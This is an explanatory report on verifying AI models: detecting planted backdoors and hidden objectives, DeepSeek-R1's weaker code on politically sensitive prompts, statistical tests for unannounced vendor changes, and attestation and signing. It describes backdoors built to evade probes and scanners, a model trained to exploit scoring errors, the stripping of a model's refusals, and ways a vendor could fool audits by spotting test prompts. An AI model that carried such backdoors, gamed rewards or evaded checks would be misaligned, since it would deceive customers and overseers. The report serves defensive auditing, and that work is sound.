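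The main backdoor in these experiments was crude, since the trigger made the model produce gibberish. A hidden flaw in otherwise good code might need more documents, or documents of a different kind. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the vendor's filters. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that harmful training data can pass an automated safety screen, so those filters are not a complete defence. The experiments are also limited by model size. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the largest model Souly's team trained.

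### Looking inside a model

A customer who has the weights can do more than send prompts. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers had taught the model about supposed errors in the scoring system used to train it, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. For instance, the model learned to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because one supposed error was that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

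Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read answers. Customers of a vendor-hosted model are in the fourth team's position. Customers with their own copy fall in between, because they have the weights but rarely the training data. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the task was in one way easier than finding a backdoor, because the chocolate turned up in ordinary conversations without a secret trigger. The teams also knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise.

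Other researchers have tried to detect a backdoor as it acts. They most often use a linear probe, a simple formula that adds up a model's internal signals and gives a warning when the total is high. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes on sleeper-agent models have reached an AUROC above 99 percent. This means that more than 99 times in 100, the probe gave a higher score to a case where the model was about to misbehave than to one where it was not. Some of these probes worked even though their designers built them from generic examples that did not contain the trigger.

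This is one of the most encouraging findings for defenders, but the attacker in these experiments had not prepared for the probe. According to the same work, an attacker could train a backdoor against a known probe, and a probe built for one family of models might fail on another. A probe also has to run while the model is in use, because during acceptance testing it would have nothing to detect unless a test happened to contain the trigger.

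Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a better fit for acceptance testing because it looks for the trigger in advance. Models tend to memorise parts of their training data, including the poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, collects strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that weights different parts of the input. The customer doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour beforehand, or to retrain the model. In a test on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

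The scanner works mainly on triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of its method on a backdoor with a looser trigger, a prompt that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had their backdoored model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the behaviour if used as a prompt. Their scoring method ranked this text second, between a bare number and a line of arithmetic. An analyst might have overlooked it unless they already suspected that the trigger involved Harry Potter.

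This test covered only one step of the scanner, on one backdoor, and the testers had a rival method to promote. Still, it suggests that a saboteur who has read about the scanner would have reason to avoid fixed phrases.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed sequence. They then broke the models' internal signals down into separate features and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so removing one may leave the backdoor working. Unlike a customer, the researchers also knew the trigger when they looked for these features.

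### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

In all these experiments the researchers planted the flaw and knew what to look for. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that someone else had built and released. According to its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt contained terms that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, but nobody has explained this pattern with certainty.

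CrowdStrike chose 50 coding tasks and wrote 121 versions of the system prompt, most of which added an irrelevant detail about the customer. The code might be for a hospital, a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The researchers ran each combination five times, or 30,250 requests to each model. They ran DeepSeek-R1 themselves, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. Another AI model scored each piece of code from 1, exceptionally secure, to 5, critically vulnerable. A person scored 85 of the answers by the same method, and compared with those scores, the AI judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

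DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added details and 27.2 percent of the time when it placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet. This is a relative increase of about 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a later trial, when researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community, DeepSeek-R1 produced a working site that stored passwords and had an administrator's page but did not check who could open that page. Its website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

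The Tibet figure of 27.2 percent is imprecise and may be too high. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so the margin of error is about five and a half percentage points either way, or more if repeated answers to the same task resemble each other. CrowdStrike also emphasized its most striking results, and the largest of 121 results will usually overstate the true effect. It did not say whether it had adjusted its significance tests for the number of comparisons. Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the bad results clustered around subjects that Beijing censors.

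CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. That training could have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which could then have worsened its work on unrelated tasks. AI researchers call this emergent misalignment. In other experiments, models that learned one narrow bad habit began to behave badly in general.

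DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its private reasoning. Training built this refusal into the weights, and DeepSeek can't operate it remotely, although CrowdStrike called it an "intrinsic kill switch".

Later work has found similar patterns in other Chinese models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that three of the four Chinese coding models tested by the consulting firm Booz Allen produced less secure code if the prompt named the US government as the customer. Luria's company, Hirundo, repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same small web service for different customers, then attacked the results with ready-made exploits, which is a sounder measure than an AI judge's opinion. The services built for a US defence contractor were 19 percent more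 likely to be hackable than those built for a Chinese one.

Hirundo then removed what it calls the model's Communist Party alignment, and the gap disappeared. The company publishes the altered model, so it has an interest in the result. The experiment also used only one coding task, with 190 services for each named customer. As of November 1, 2026, nobody had independently replicated the finding and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). If the result holds up, it fits the innocent explanation at least as well as the sinister one, because removing political training would also remove its side effects.

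*SecDrift* (2026) tested whether the names of industries affect the security of a model's code and found no significant effect in either direction. This weakens a possible objection to CrowdStrike's result, that any irrelevant detail might change the quality of the code. *SecDrift* did not test political terms, so it doesn't confirm CrowdStrike's result.

For a customer, whether a test would have caught the problem matters more than its cause. The customer would need about 400 answers with the sensitive term and 400 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19 to 27.2 percent at the usual significance level. That is a small test, but the customer would have to think of trying Tibet. If the term appeared in one of every 10,000 ordinary test prompts, it would raise the overall rate of vulnerable code by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.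 CrowdStrike advised companies to test a model in the setting where they plan to use it, because generic benchmarks are not enough.

### The version already installed

A joint report in November 2026 by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party raised the same concern about American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The report found that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this finding drew partly on research showing that some Chinese models wrote less secure code on politically sensitive prompts. On that point, the House report gives official support to experiments like CrowdStrike's but adds no experiment of its own.

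The committees' concern differs from the Pentagon's fear about Claude because it doesn't depend on a future update. Whatever a Chinese developer's training put into the weights is there from the first download, and refusing updates would leave it in place. The foreword warns that such a model can also spread unnoticed. A company can modify and rename it, and products built on the result then behave as the original developer trained the model to, without customers being told where it came from.

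Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not allege that any of the companies had broken the law.

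People other than the original developer could also introduce a hidden flaw. The committees reported that someone had cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, for an estimated $4,400. That change removed a safeguard rather than planting a backdoor, but it shows how cheaply a person between the developer and the customer can alter a downloaded model's behaviour.

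The committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from, a list of the AI components in each product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They also want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In their report, they compare the problem with Huawei's telephone equipment and warn that removal could take years. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

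With a list of components, companies would know which products to test, but not which prompts to try. Companies that use a downloaded model have one advantage over customers of a vendor-hosted one. The weights of their copy stay the same between tests, so when researchers discover a new trigger, a company can try it on the exact model it has been using.

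## Testing a vendor-hosted model for unannounced changes

A customer of a vendor-hosted model sees only the model's answers and has no fixed copy to test. The answers vary from one request to the next even if the vendor has changed nothing. To detect an unannounced change, the customer has to work out whether today's answers differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

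An early attempt showed how easily such a comparison can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84.0 percent of the time and the June version 51.1 percent. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning, even when prompted to think step by step.

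Many users already suspected OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 to save money and took the study as confirmation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The version of the study they reviewed had tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was testing for divisors. The study had also marked down the June version's code for having extra text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

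Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84.0 and 51.1 percent come from this mixed set. The two accounts can be reconciled because about 95 percent of the composite numbers in the range have a factor below 30, and Narayanan and Kapoor had left those out. The March version probably recognised easy composites such as 9,175 and guessed at the hard ones.

The episode shows why testers should not rely on scores to detect changes. On a set of hard-to-classify numbers, half prime and half composite, a model that always answers "prime" scores 50 percent, and so does one that always answers "composite". A vendor could replace the first model with the second and reverse every answer without changing the score. On a set containing only primes, the same swap would lower the score from 100 percent to zero, even though neither model can tell primes from composites. A tester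 should therefore compare the answers themselves to detect a change, and use a separate, balanced test to judge whether the change did any harm.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs no correct answers. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses some prompts. The researchers mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
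2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a reference. This can be a copy of the published weights on the tester's own machine, or the same service at an earlier date.
3. The tester collects as many answers from the service, using the same settings.
4. A formula measures how far apart the two sets are.
5. The tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large.

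The formula calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, *k*, which is a rule for scoring how alike two answers to the same prompt are. If *a* and *a′* are answers from the reference, and *b* and *b′* are answers from the service, then:

MMD = average *k*(*a*, *a′*) + average *k*(*b*, *b′*) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, so the MMD is close to zero. It rises above zero if the models differ, because answers then resemble their own set more than the other.

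Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit" and the kernel is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. (*AgentProv* (2026) uses this kind of kernel to compare which tools an AI agent chooses.) The reference gives "apple" three times and "pear" once, while the service gives "pear" three times and "apple" once. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so the kernel averages 0.5. Between the sets, six of the 16 pairs match, so it averages 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

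These eight answers can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and 34 of those splits give an MMD of at least 0.25. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time (a p-value of 0.49), so the test gives no real evidence that the model changed. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one in 50,000 random splits would produce a gap this large.

For longer answers, Gao and colleagues got the best results from a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Because it compares each position separately, it can miss changes in how words are combined. Suppose a vendor replaces a model that answers "red car" or "blue bus" equally often with one that answers "red bus" or "blue car" equally often. Each word is as common in each position as before, so the true MMD is zero. Other kernels can detect any difference in principle,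 but they need many more samples.

With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4 percent of the time. The alterations were watermarking, which leaves a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Detection rates varied greatly by model. The test always detected 8-bit quantization in Llama-3 70B but detected it in Llama-3.1 8B only 8 percent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

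After the researchers trained a model on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time, even using only Wikipedia prompts. This matters for security because a vendor that retrains a model to plant a backdoor may also alter its answers to ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger.

### Eleven of 31 services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1 percent and failed a service only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the common half-precision one. The most expensive test cost 93 cents. Eleven services failed, far more than chance would explain.

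All of Perplexity's services failed. One service was about as far from Meta's Llama-3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Amazon Bedrock also had several failures, so a cloud company that protects customers from the vendor's changes may introduce changes of its own. Together AI's services all passed. The researchers disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI and said they had not shared the work with any of the audited companies before publishing it.

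A failed test does not identify the cause, which could be quantization, a wrong setting or a different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. The audit also compared hosting companies' models with a public original at one point in time, so it is not evidence about vendors that change their own closed models.

### One letter an hour

Some services return, with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely candidates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply and recorded these numbers. They then compared each token's average log probability in one period with its average in the next.

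At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, this test costs $0.14 a year per service, against $146 for sampling equally often with the MMD test. It is also more sensitive. On altered copies of five small models, it could detect retraining on a single example, but a lighter form of retraining, which changes the weights much less, was hard to detect with any method. Retraining usually shifts all the weights a little, so one irrelevant letter is enough to detect it.

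The researchers watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with downloadable weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 services. They could not confirm the changes independently, and their method cannot tell whether a change came from new weights or new chips. Of the four companies they asked, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

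Tests that use log probabilities depend on the vendor's cooperation. Only 23 percent of the services that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, returned log probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's did not as of March 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works without them. It looks for prompts on which the model has more than one top choice for its next token. A tiny change in the model then shifts which token it favors, and the tester can see the difference in the text. The method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones and performs about as well as the best tests that use log probabilities.

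### What defeats the tests

A hosted model's outputs can vary even when the vendor has not changed the model. Log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests because chips process many customers' requests together, and the mix affects the arithmetic. When Cai and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in two models' answers, commercial services still never exactly matched the researchers' own copies across 100 prompts. Companies also choose settings such as the temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and the default system prompt, usually without documenting them, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. A sensitive test may produce a false alarm because of these settings.

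*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to distinguish swapped models from changed settings. Its audit flagged a different model in 78 percent of trials and a small temperature change in only 8 percent, but it also flagged a change in reasoning effort in 61 percent. That is a false alarm if the tester only wants to catch swapped models, but such an alert might have helped Claude Code users in March 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default effort.

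A vendor that alters only some of its answers is harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues took 20 percent of answers from a quantized model and the rest from the original, the MMD test detected the substitution no better than chance. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8 percent of requests, so a sample of 250 answers would have included about two affected ones.

A vendor might recognise test prompts, for example by matching them against known benchmark questions, then answer them with the genuine model and send everything else to a substitute. A test that sends the prompt "x" every hour would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this deception could leave inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would hurt the vendor's reputation more than an undisclosed update. That should deter a company that only wants to save money on chips, but it is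 less likely to deter a saboteur. Customers can make their tests harder to recognise by drawing prompts from their own work and sending them from their usual account.

The vendor's terms may discourage testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine vendors restrict benchmarking outright or have clauses on competing products broad enough to cover it.

The most serious gap is changes confined to rare inputs. A sample of 250 answers is even less likely than a round of acceptance tests to include a rare trigger, and one odd answer would barely change the average. Retraining often changes other answers too, which makes it easier to detect, but a vendor could leave the weights alone and add a routing rule that sends one customer's requests, or requests on one subject, to an altered model. Outside auditors would see no difference, because their requests would still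 reach the original. A model with the digital-signature backdoor devised by Goldwasser and colleagues would also pass, because testers without the secret key would get the same answers as from the original.

A closed model has no published weights to use as a reference, so the customer can compare the service only with its past answers. This comparison can reveal a change but can't show that the original model was sound, because a backdoor present from the start would be part of the baseline. The customer also has to collect the baseline before suspecting a change, because it can't collect the original model's answers after the model has been changed.

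### What a pinned version promises

Pinned versions are supposed to make such testing unnecessary. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini sent the same 5,400 prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The prompts asked how much to invest in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university. Over the year, the overall pattern of favouritism changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), whereas a repeat five weeks later detected no further change. In the first round, for example, the model recommended investing more in founders with French names than in those with white American names, but a year later it did not.

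This evidence is only suggestive. No single preference changed enough to pass the strictest statistical test, and the 2025 records omit the version name the service reported. Facchini also could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights or only the way it served them.

According to documentation quoted in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy is to leave a released model's weights and configuration unchanged. The study nevertheless found that a pinned Claude model reasoned before answering in 59 percent of trials in June but in every trial of a later run, and concluded that pinning a model's weights does not pin its behavior.

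Vendors' documents leave room for unannounced changes. Facchini reviewed the terms and documentation of six companies on October 29, 2026, and found that none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. Four companies offered pinned versions, but only Anthropic promised without restriction that the model itself would stay the same. That promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings, so Fable 5's new filter in July did not break it. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output.

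Some model names that appear to specify a fixed version are aliases, which the vendor can point at a new model at any time. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. They also found that none of the nine vendors gave outsiders a way to verify that the version they were using was the one described in its safety evaluation. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to solving this by identifying each version with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. A customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, unless hardware attestation can confirm which version is running.

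### When a version is retired

A vendor eventually switches off every pinned version, and the customer then has to accept a different model or leave. Facchini compared the notice that companies promise for their generally available models with the notice they gave:

| Company | Notice promised | Notice given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large, 2024 version) |
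| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models studied |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date found (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal compliance, but the company gave no reason for shortening it. Anthropic's 60-day notice period appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, so the company can revise it.

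Customers can also miss a model's retirement. Since October 8, 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still works, so a customer's software keeps running without an error. Google announced the change in its changelog, but not in the model's responses.

Test results for the old version do not carry over to the new one. In Facchini's experiment, when the older DeepSeek model chose to invest, it gave founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other founders. With its successor, that gap fell to about €9,400, but elite founders' advantage in the rate of getting funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A customer who retested only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

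*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers automate their acceptance tests as "compatibility gates", which block a new version that falls short of their safety and performance standards. Customers have to finish testing while both versions are available, so the notice period limits how thorough the tests can be. Customers who buy access through another company sometimes get more time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

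## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and other limits on what a vendor can change

A vendor's good intentions do not protect its customers if a government can force the vendor to act against them. On February 16, 2016, federal magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI search an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the FBI had a warrant but no passcode, and the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

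iPhones run only operating software that Apple has signed, so the FBI could not write its own. The U.S. government (2016) argued in its application that Apple had "the exclusive technical means" to help. The U.S. District Court's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter guesses electronically and remove any delay that the software added between them. It suggested a signed software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would run on that phone and no other. Apple's *Customer Letter* (2016) warned that the government could use the same power to make the company write software that intercepted messages or switched on a phone's microphone.

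Apple never wrote the file. The government dropped its request in March 2016 after someone else unlocked the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* documents a parallel New York case, in which another magistrate judge had refused a similar request on February 29. The dispute showed that a court might order a company to make a special update for one device, but left open whether the order would survive an appeal.

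Either way, the government could ask for the file only because Apple could make it. A vendor that cannot secretly give one customer different software has less power for a government to commandeer or for an intruder or rogue employee to abuse.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run AI features that are too demanding for a phone. The server has to read a request to answer it, so the phone can't simply keep the contents encrypted throughout, as it does with iMessage. Apple wanted to guarantee that nobody else could read the request, including its own staff, and to let outsiders check the guarantee. The aim was privacy, but the same machinery limits secret updates. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how it works:

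1. Apple builds a software image, which contains the operating system and the programs that run the model, and signs it. A server runs only signed code, and nobody can load more code while it is running. Apple left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use.
2. Apple records the image's measurements in a transparency log, a public record to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them undetected. A measurement is a hash, which changes if the file does. Apple also publishes the image so that researchers can inspect it.
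3. Each server's hardware signs an attestation of the software it is running.
4. The user's device compares the attestation with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it.

The third step is the hardest to fake. On most secure hardware, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains. A cloud company operating the machine can't forge the signature. On PCC's original servers, however, Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and writes the software. To reduce how much others have to trust it, Apple photographs the components of each server before sealing it, has several teams cross-check the records, and lets an outside observer monitor the process.

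### A special version for one user

To serve one person altered software, Apple would first have to put the altered version in the log, where anyone could see that it existed, because the person's device won't send data to software that isn't logged. Apple would then have to steer that person's requests to a server running the altered version, which the design makes difficult. A relay operated by another company hides the device's network address. The device proves that it may use the service with a token made by blind signature, which means Apple signs the token without seeing it and can't recognise it later. The load balancer, which suggests servers to the device, has no information about whose request it is handling. To be sure of reaching one user, Apple would have to install the altered version on a large share of its servers.

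But the altered version could go to everyone and misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as the target's name. Hiding the user's identity from the load balancer doesn't prevent this, because the server has to read the prompt to answer it. Researchers could look for such a backdoor in the published image, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image. Until it does, outsiders can see that the software has changed, but not how.

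Some settings that control a server's behaviour can also change while it is running. ConductAtlas's July 2026 copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide lists "runtime-configurable properties" and files that Apple distributes to servers from the cloud. Apple documents which programs use these settings, so they aren't secret, but a researcher who examines only the software image may miss their effect.

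A larger gap is that Apple also writes the software that checks the attestation on the user's device. PCC's log covers the code on the servers, so it would not reveal an iPhone update that skipped this check. An order like the one in 2016 could require Apple to make such an update for a single phone. PCC makes it much harder for Apple to misuse its servers, but users still depend on Apple's updates to their devices.

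### Who has checked it

Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access to PCC, then opened its research tools to everyone in October 2024. Anyone with a suitable Mac can run the server software in a simulated environment and read the source code of some components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists bounties of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code, which would break the link between the log and what a server is running.

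In July 2026, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, from the security company Sentry, announced that one of the company's researchers had received $150,000 for a vulnerability in PCC. The payment is evidence that outside inspection works and that a system designed with unusual care can still ship with a serious flaw.

The most thorough independent study concentrated on the user's side. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on iPhones and Macs and confirmed that it uses the protocol Apple describes. They also tampered with the tokens that authorise requests, and found that the servers did not always make the checks that Apple had documented:

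- A "one-time" token worked between two and five times.
- Tokens copied from one Mac worked on another, although Apple's documentation says that the server checks whether a user's two kinds of token belong together.
- The server accepted a token with a blank signature. Apple's published source code contains a check for this, but it appeared to be switched off.

The researchers also found a value that could link several requests from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by sending all the parts needed to make the link only to the server that handles the request. None of these findings would let Apple run software that isn't in the log, but they do concern the anonymity that makes it hard to target one user. The missing signature check also shows that published code is an unreliable guide to what a running service does.

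Apple could narrow that gap with reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get the exact file Apple ships. PCC doesn't have them, and Apple publishes only part of the source, so researchers must work backwards from the finished program, which is slow and more error-prone.

Dittmar and colleagues also repeated some of their questions to test whether the model had changed between December 2025 and early March 2026. They got the same results, although Apple had announced a new model in January. PCC has no public interface for such tests, so the researchers had to disable security protections on their own Macs to send the questions.

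### PCC on Google's servers, and its rivals

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and a Google security chip, and run Apple models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. Google Cloud (2026) says the two companies built the platform together to Apple's requirements.

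The arrangement makes users rely on more companies, but no single company can vouch for the whole system. Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data if compromised. It also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system. When Apple announced the expansion, it said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so early users had fewer of them.

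PCC's guarantees do not cover every model that an iPhone can use. If a user chooses to send a question to ChatGPT through Siri, OpenAI's servers answer it, and PCC's log does not record what those servers run.

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on the company's TPU chips. For the first release, Google relied on an outside review of the design by NCC Group (2025) and promised more ways for others to verify the system later. The review covered, among other things, how the transparency log matches software and whether administrators could reach private data. Such an audit applies to the system at one point in time, whereas a PCC user's device checks the server for every request.

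In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a layer that will let assistants remember a user across devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the layer as planned. Apple built PCC to delete a user's data after each response, though its guide now also describes an agent that keeps limited information between requests. Stored memories affect later answers, so an attacker who could edit them could change those answers without changing the model. A system that stores memories therefore needs to protect them from tampering as well as from unauthorized reading.

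Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. The user's phone checks the server's attestation against a log kept by an outside company, whereas Apple keeps its own log and lets others audit it. Outside control of the log makes it harder for the vendor to show one user a different version from the one everyone else sees.

These are consumer services, but businesses can build the same check into their own software. Google Cloud offers tools that verify a server's attestation before an application sends it a prompt. A business could make its check stricter than Apple's by accepting only versions it has tested, rather than any version the vendor has logged. The vendor could still release a new version, but could not move the business's requests to it until the business agreed.

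### Hashes and signatures

Customers who download a model can use a simpler check. They can calculate the hash of their copy and compare it with the one the vendor published. If a single digit in the weights has changed, the hashes will differ. This detects damage during the download and tampering by whoever hosts the file, but an intruder who controls the vendor's website can replace both the file and the hash.

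A digital signature closes that gap because the intruder would also need the vendor's secret signing key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in 2025. A large model usually comes as many files, including weights, settings and the vocabulary that turns text into tokens. The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If someone swaps, adds or removes a file, the customer's check fails.

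Signing keys are hard to protect, and a thief who steals one can sign anything. The OpenSSF tool can therefore use Sigstore, a service that gives signers a key that is valid for only a few minutes after they log in, and records the signature in a public log. A thief who breaks into the signer's account can still sign a bad model, but this leaves a record that the account's owner can find.

If an intruder, an employee or the vendor itself changes the weights before the vendor signs them, the signature can't reveal the change.

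### A second approver

A vendor can make signing more secure by requiring two people to approve each release, but this works only if the software enforces the requirement. In May 2025, someone got around xAI's review process and changed Grok's prompt. If the servers had accepted only prompts signed by two people, one person could not have made the change alone.

Two employees of the same company can still receive the same order from their boss or a court, so the second approver is more independent if they work for the customer. In this arrangement, the vendor signs a new version, the customer tests it and adds its own signature, and the machines load only versions with both signatures. The vendor then can't install anything by itself, and an intruder needs to break into both organisations. The weak point is the customer's test, which may miss a hidden flaw.

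### Isolated copies and the ability to go back

The customer can also run its own copy on a network with no connection to the vendor, as the US military did with Claude. This prevents remote changes and withdrawal, but doesn't protect against a flaw already in the copy, such as a backdoor that activates on a particular date. The customer still needs digital signatures to confirm that nobody tampered with a new version in transit.

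A customer should keep the old weights, system prompt, filters and serving software so that it can restore the previous version if a new one turns out to be bad. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025, even though it ran the model itself. Restoring the old version limits further damage but does not undo earlier damage. For example, any flawed code that the bad version wrote will stay in the customer's products until someone finds it.

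Allowing a return to old versions can be dangerous, because an old version still has a valid signature and an attacker can install it to bring back a vulnerability that the vendor has fixed. To prevent this on iPhones, Apple stops approving installations of old releases. That also stops owners who dislike an update from returning to the previous version. A customer that keeps its own list of approved versions can block the dangerous ones without letting the vendor decide which versions it can run.

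### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Unlike attestation, which requires trusting a chip, a proof of inference relies on mathematics. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to specific model weights without revealing them. With each answer, the vendor supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof with far less computation than running the model would take. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights, so the vendor can keep them secret.

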